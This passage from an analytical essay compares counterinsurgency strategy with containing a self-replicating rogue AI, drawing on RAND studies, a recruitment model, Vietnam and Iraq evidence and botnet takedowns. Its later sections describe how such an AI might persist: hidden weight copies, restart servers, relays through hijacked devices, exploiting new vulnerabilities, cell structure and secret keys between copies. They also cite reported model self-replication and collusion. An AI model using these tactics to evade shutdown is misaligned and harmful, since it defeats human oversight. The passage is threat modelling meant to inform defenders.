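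Resettlement made it harder for the guerrillas to recruit, but it affected their food supply sooner. Soldiers could search people on their way to the fields, and in some areas shopkeepers had to puncture tins as they sold them so that the food would spoil before it reached the jungle. Cutting off food can put pressure on existing fighters within weeks, whereas a shortage of recruits takes much longer to have an effect. In this respect, cutting off a rogue AI's hardware is more like cutting off food than cutting off recruits.

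Resettlement was one of several reasons the government won the war. Political hopes of a military victory had faded by the middle of 1951. General Gerald Templer, who took over in February 1952, improved conditions in the villages and introduced local elections and a programme to give citizenship to foreigners born in Malaya, most of whom were Chinese. Britain also promised independence once the emergency ended. Historians disagree about whether these reforms or the control of people and food mattered more. The government also had about 60,000 police, 40,000 foreign troops and a home guard of more than 250,000, which few governments could match.

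Other governments have had less success with resettlement. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) compared 30 wars and found that the weight of evidence was against it. *Paths to Victory*, which covers more wars, found minimal support for it. People who lose their homes have a new grievance and may join the rebels. A company may sue the government for shutting down its servers, but it is unlikely to side with a rogue AI as a result.

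*Paths to Victory* also found only minimal support for amnesties. A copy of an AI has no obvious reason to accept one, but the people hosting it might. Someone who had agreed to run a copy on a gaming PC would be more likely to report it if the law protected them from punishment.

### Support in 71 insurgencies

*Paths to Victory* covers all 71 insurgencies that, by its count, ended between 1944 and 2010. The researchers wrote a history of each war, divided it into phases and coded nearly 300 factors. They then tested 24 ideas about how to defeat an insurgency. They left 12 wars out of the statistical comparison, nearly all because the end of colonialism or apartheid had largely decided the result.

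Their most useful finding here concerns tangible support, which means an insurgency's supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and sanctuary. Every government that won had reduced this support substantially. The published figures for the remaining 59 wars imply the following:

| | Government won | Government lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced tangible support, but insurgents kept popular support | 12 | 2 |
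| Reduced tangible support, and insurgents lacked popular support | 16 | 0 |
| Did not reduce tangible support | 0 | 29 |

The government lost three of the 29 wars in the bottom row even though most of the population supported it. Rebels can manage without popular support if a foreign state or supporters abroad keep them supplied.

Christopher Paul, the study's lead author, writes in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013) that governments have cut off insurgents' support by some combination of persuading local people to give less help, controlling borders and using diplomacy against foreign backers. Governments that used brute force lost more often. Of the 33 that combined collective punishment with escalating repression, 23 lost, compared with 8 of the other 26.

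The study may overstate how sharply the factors separate winners from losers, because the researchers judged each factor after the war, when they knew who had won. People also stop supplying rebels who are about to be defeated, so a loss of support can be an effect of the government's winning. The study also produced a scorecard of 15 good and 11 bad practices that sorts all 59 wars correctly, but the researchers built it from those same wars. It would be more convincing if it predicted the outcomes of later ones.

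The study's main limitation for a comparison with AI is that it groups recruits with every other kind of tangible support, so it doesn't show whether a government did better to stop people from joining or to stop guns and money from arriving. It supports attacking an insurgency's inputs in general, but not the narrower claim that manpower is the one to attack. A rogue AI depends on money and a safe place to run as well as compute, so its opponent might also have several inputs to choose from.

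### Sanctuaries

*Paths to Victory* strongly supports border control, because many insurgencies keep bases in a neighbouring country. In 1957 France built an electrified fence along Algeria's border with Tunisia, laid mines beside it and stationed about 80,000 troops behind it. Within a year few fighters were getting through, and thousands were stuck in Tunisia. France still left Algeria in 1962. RAND leaves that war out of its core cases, so it doesn't count against the finding, but it shows that a government can close a border and still lose.

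A sanctuary can also keep a beaten movement alive. After the emergency in Malaya ended in 1960, a few hundred guerrillas held out in southern Thailand and did not formally lay down their arms until 1989, though they never threatened to take power in that time. Active support from a foreign government can matter far more than sanctuary alone, as Sudan's did for the Lord's Resistance Army. Another RAND study, as reported by Inside Defense, found that an insurgency usually loses once a state sponsor withdraws its support.

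A rogue AI could find sanctuary at any distance, wherever there are accelerators, electricity, an internet connection and people in charge who refuse to switch it off. Barnett thinks other countries might manage a few uncooperative states with diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if those states had built up enough untracked hardware. A government might shelter a rogue AI because the AI was attacking a rival, or because the government didn't believe the accusation.

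Even friendly governments can be slow to help each other. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request for evidence. In Palisade's experiment, a model spread through four countries in under three hours. Governments can act faster in an emergency, but only if they already know whom to call.

A private company can provide a sanctuary too. In September 2019, after an investigation of nearly five years, more than 600 German police officers raided a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, where a company rented servers to online drug markets and asked no questions. A company like this would suit a rogue AI, but the company would need accelerators, which are more expensive and easier to trace than ordinary servers.

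Other countries could try to isolate a sanctuary by blocking its internet addresses. The AI could get around this by routing its traffic through hijacked devices elsewhere, so that it appeared to come from ordinary homes. TV boxes are poorly suited to running a model but can relay messages well. Two million of them could connect a few accelerators in a sanctuary to the rest of the world, much as smugglers connect a guerrilla base to villages across the border.

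Cutting off the supply of new chips would work more slowly. Guerrillas in a neighbouring country can recruit refugees for as long as they keep arriving, and can later recruit the children who grow up there. A sanctuary that could neither make nor import accelerators would lose computing power over several years as its old ones failed, unless smugglers brought in replacements.

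## How each base recovers after losses

An adversary that loses fighters or machines stays weakened only if it can't replace them. An attack that kills insurgents may also lead other people to join the insurgency.

### Force that creates recruits

Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, built a mathematical model of this link. In their model, the government fights a small guerrilla group that is spread through the population and hard to tell apart from it. Soldiers with good intelligence hit insurgents. Without it, they hit bystanders, and this brings the insurgency more support and more recruits. The full model also covers the government's losses and reinforcements. A simplified version of the part about insurgents is

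dI/dt = −γG × [μ + (1 − μ) × I/P] + θ × γG × (1 − μ) × (1 − I/P).

I is the number of insurgents, P the total population and G the number of soldiers. Each soldier hits γ people a month, so together they hit γG. The quality of intelligence, μ, is the share of attacks that hit an insurgent whom the soldiers have identified. The other attacks hit people at random, so each has an I/P chance of hitting an insurgent. Each bystander casualty produces θ recruits.

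In an invented district of 100,000 people with 1,000 insurgents, soldiers hit 100 people a month and every two bystander casualties produce one recruit, so θ is 0.5. If μ is 0.3, the soldiers hit about 31 insurgents and 69 bystanders each month. The insurgency gains 35 recruits and grows by 4. If μ is 0.4, the insurgency loses 41 members, gains 30 and shrinks by 11.

More soldiers would not help the government when μ is 0.3. Losses and recruitment are both proportional to the number of people hit, γG, so doubling the soldiers would make the insurgency grow by 8 a month instead of 4. As long as insurgents are a small part of the population, their number falls only if μ exceeds θ/(1 + θ), which is one third in this example.

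Kress and Szechtman conclude that even under assumptions that favour the government, the government can't eradicate the insurgency by force and can at best contain it at a fixed level. In the simplified equation with μ at 0.3, that level is about 4,800 insurgents, because at that size random attacks hit enough of them to offset recruitment.

In the simplified equation, the government would eliminate the insurgency if μ stayed at 0.4. But intelligence is likely to get worse as the group shrinks, since fewer people know a member. Suppose μ is 0.4 when there are 1,000 insurgents and falls in proportion to their number. The group then shrinks to about 820 and stays there. To shrink it further, the government would have to improve its intelligence or give people less reason to join.

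### What happens after bystanders die

The model depends heavily on the value of θ, and researchers have tried to find out whether it is above zero. The most direct evidence about local fighters comes from Vietnam. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) uses the way an American military computer rounded hamlets' security scores. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score from 1 to 5. The computer rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, and the Air Force used the result as one factor in choosing targets. A hamlet with a score of 2.49 therefore appeared as a 2 and was more likely to be a target than one with 2.51, which appeared as a 3, although the two were almost equally secure.

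The average amount of bombing in the sample, compared with none, raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad made up of local people by 27 percentage points. Such squads were present in 38 per cent of observations. Bombing also raised the chance of a Viet Cong attack by 9 points and lowered the chance that the government collected taxes by 25 points. The damage to security then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

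Dell and Querubin found no such effects during a 1969 trial in which the military calculated the scores but did not distribute them. This supports their view that bombing was the cause. They also found little sign that insurgents had moved from one village to another. However, their data record whether a village had a squad, but not how many people joined it.

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro studied Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They reasoned that whether a stray bullet kills a passer-by is largely chance, given how violent the district already is. They therefore compared weeks when districts had similar recent attack histories but different numbers of civilian deaths. Each civilian killed by Coalition forces predicted 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 people the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, so it led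 to about 0.9 extra attacks in a district of average size. The effect lasted two to five weeks.

The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. Condra and Shapiro also ran a regression on week-to-week changes in all districts, which gave only 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 people for each death, about a sixtieth of the estimate from comparing similar weeks. In Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, that comparison showed the largest effect, but the regression showed no statistically significant one.

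Condra and Shapiro think the extra attacks happened because civilians gave the Coalition less information, not because more people joined the insurgency. The increase was in shootings and roadside bombs, the attacks a neighbour's tip is most likely to prevent, and not in rocket and mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from a distance. Killings of civilians by insurgents predicted fewer attacks on Coalition forces, though the evidence for this is weaker. If Condra and Shapiro are right, bystander deaths caused by the Coalition lower μ in the Kress and Szechtman equation, whatever their effect on recruitment.

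Recruitment may have mattered more in Afghanistan. Dell and Querubin cite earlier work by Condra, Shapiro and two colleagues that linked civilian casualties there to more violence over six weeks to six months, which is long enough for new fighters to join. According to RFE/RL, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average-sized Afghan district over the next six weeks.

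Evidence from Chechnya points the other way. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on villages between 2000 and 2005. Much of this shelling was close to random. Soldiers at one base followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times and places to make movement risky for insurgents. Lyall attributes most of the shelling from the other base to drunken soldiers and accidents.

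Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians had not shelled and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelled villages' average therefore fell by 0.51 attacks more, which is 24 per cent of their average before the strike.

Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against insurgents who bring danger and can't protect them. Insurgents who depend on the village may then have to stop attacking. But fewer attacks don't necessarily mean fewer recruits, and 90 days may be too short for a grievance to lead someone to join. Recorded deaths also averaged fewer than two per strike, so the strikes are poor evidence about heavy bombing. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, and villagers may have doubted that the insurgents could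 win.

These studies don't give a single value for θ. It seems to have been positive in the bombed parts of Vietnam, but it may be close to zero or negative where people think joining the insurgents will make them less safe. A government can't safely assume either result before it attacks.

### The same equation for machines

Destroying an accelerator doesn't bring the rogue AI any new ones. Suppose an AI runs on 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in a region, and the authorities disconnect 100 a month. Let μ be the share of disconnections based on correct identification, and assume the rest hit machines at random. If θ is zero, the recruitment term disappears. The table compares the monthly change for the AI with that for the invented insurgency.

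| Quality of intelligence, μ | Insurgents, θ = 0.5 | Accelerators, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +34 | −11 |
| 0.3 | +4 | −31 |
| 0.4 | −11 | −41 |
| 0.6 | −41 | −60 |

Poor intelligence slows the authorities down, but it doesn't make their efforts against the AI counterproductive. The AI will probably try to replace what it loses. If it gains 50 accelerators a month by renting or hacking, it grows by 19 a month when μ is 0.3. If the authorities disconnect 200 machines a month, the AI shrinks, because it loses 61 accelerators and still gains only 50. With the same intelligence, doubling the attacks on the insurgency would make it grow faster.

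Harm to bystanders could bring back some of the feedback. Someone who loses a business because of a wrongful disconnection might be angry enough to host a copy of the AI. But if one in a hundred wrongful disconnections produced a host, and each host supplied one accelerator, the AI would gain less than one accelerator a month.

Losing cooperation would be more serious. A cloud company that has lost too many honest customers might stop reporting suspicious ones, which would lower μ, much as civilian deaths seem to have done in Iraq. A government might refuse to help after a shut-off disrupted the country's hospitals. If 200 of the AI's accelerators were in that country, disconnections elsewhere could not bring the total below 200. The AI would then be contained at a fixed level, like the insurgency in Kress and Szechtman's model.

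### What survives in storage

An insurgency that loses an experienced fighter also loses what that fighter knew about paths, contacts and explosives. A recruit can take the fighter's place but has to learn the work. A rogue AI loses no skill when an accelerator stops, as long as a copy of its weights survives. Kimi K2.6's compressed weights, for example, fit on a portable drive, which needs no electricity in storage.

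Interdiction therefore lowers the number of running copies, but not the number that could run if hardware became available again. To prevent a restart permanently, defenders would have to find every stored copy of the weights. If they have an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding all n copies is 0.95^n, which is 60 per cent for 10 copies and 0.6 per cent for 100.

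If the AI uses an open-weight model, hunting for the weights is pointless because anyone can lawfully download them. The rogue AI then differs from other users of the model in its instructions and notes, which can be a few text files and are even easier to hide than the weights.

Something has to restart the stored copy, though. An ordinary server without an accelerator could do this by checking every day for hardware to rent or break into, so shutting down all the accelerators wouldn't necessarily prevent the AI from recovering.

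A restarted copy would have all the skills in its weights, but nothing the AI learned while running, such as passwords or the addresses of other copies. It would have to recover these from saved notes, and some of the passwords would no longer work. An insurgent who returns after a year in hiding has a similar problem with old contacts.

Time in storage also gives defenders a chance to repair the weaknesses that the AI used before. Repairs can permanently stop an ordinary worm, which has a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit. They may not stop a worm that can reason, because an old set of weights can exploit newly published weaknesses. The worm that Guan and colleagues built read published security notices and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended.

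How fast the AI recovers depends mostly on whether it can get back into the machines it lost. If defenders shut down 9,900 of 10,000 copies but leave the machines as easy to enter as before, the remaining 100 copies could replace the losses in about six hours at the 54-minute doubling time calculated from Palisade's experiment, or in about a month at the five-day doubling time assumed for household devices. If the machines stay disconnected, the AI can't recover until it finds others.

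An insurgency that fell from 10,000 members to 100 would need much longer to recover. If each member can bring in one newcomer every ten months, as in the earlier example, and nobody leaves, the insurgency gets back to 10,000 in about four years.

### How botnets came back

No rogue AI is known to have recovered from a large shutdown, so the closest available evidence is about botnets. The Emotet botnet spread through spam emails, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized control of its infrastructure, according to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*. The operation also led to the arrest of some of the people involved, according to *Return of Emotet malware* (Desai, 2021). Police later used the seized infrastructure to remove the malware from infected computers.

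Emotet returned on 14 November, about ten months after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues note that TrickBot had itself survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. Emotet could start again with another group's machines, much as a defeated guerrilla band might rebuild with help from an ally.

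The new Emotet was small at first. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that it sent less spam than the old botnet had at full strength. Its infrastructure nearly doubled soon afterwards, according to ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021). Emotet therefore took ten months to reappear, and would have taken longer to regain its old size.

DanaBot, which criminals used to steal bank details, reappeared sooner. Police in several countries disrupted it in May 2025, and security researchers found a new version that November. These two cases don't show how often takedowns fail, because botnets that never return attract much less attention.

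Emotet's operators lost their network in a takedown, but this did not prevent them from obtaining the program that builds the malware, according to a researcher quoted in HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. With that program they could make another network, so it had much the same role as stored weights would have for a rogue AI.

However, people brought Emotet back. Trend Micro reports that the operators of Conti, a ransomware gang, strongly influenced its return. Some of the ten months may have been spent avoiding arrest, finding partners or deciding whether the business was still worthwhile. An AI that could restart itself might not need that time, so six to ten months could be far too long an estimate of its recovery time.

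The Emotet botnet, however, could run on ordinary Windows computers, which are everywhere, while a capable model needs accelerators. If defenders kept control of the accelerators, a rogue AI might take longer to recover than Emotet did, or never recover. Botnet recovery times are therefore better evidence that the means of rebuilding can survive a takedown than of how quickly a rogue AI would return.

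### Defectors, informers and copies

A guerrilla who defects does more harm to an insurgency than one who dies, because a defector can identify the others. In the Kress and Szechtman equation, a defection lowers I, the number of insurgents, and raises μ, the government's level of intelligence. Each arrest can then produce information that leads to the next. In Malaya, surrendered guerrillas were an important source of intelligence.

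Governments can make it easier for civilians to inform on insurgents. An American officer writes in War on the Rocks that during a first deployment to Afghanistan, civilians could pass on information only by coming to the base gate in daylight. During a second deployment, the officer's unit and its Afghan partners concentrated on gathering information. They received tips and captured insurgent financiers and forgers.

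Nobody yet knows whether copies of one model would betray one another. Identical copies may have the same goals and no private interest in a reward. A defender can't offer one of them safety for its family or a new life abroad. Researchers who design safeguards against untrustworthy models take collusion seriously and don't assume that a model will report a copy of itself.

Copies with the same weights don't always behave alike. In Palisade's tests, the same model sometimes tried to hack a server and copy itself there, and sometimes refused. Many of the OpenAI agents on the unauthorised message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Refusing to take part is different from informing on the others, but it shows that a shared origin doesn't guarantee cooperation. Copies that keep separate notes for months, or change their weights, could also come to disagree.

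If copies do defect, they might do so in large numbers. Guerrillas have different lives and reasons for fighting, so an offer that persuades one may not persuade another, but an argument or instruction that leads one copy of a model to reveal its accounts might work on many others. Defenders who have the weights could look for such a message by trying thousands of versions on their own copies, whereas an interrogator gets few chances with a prisoner. The defenders could also run a copy that poses as a member of the rogue population and asks the others where they are. The rogue AI could protect itself by requiring a secret key for messages between copies, or by dividing the copies into cells, as the IRA did with its members.
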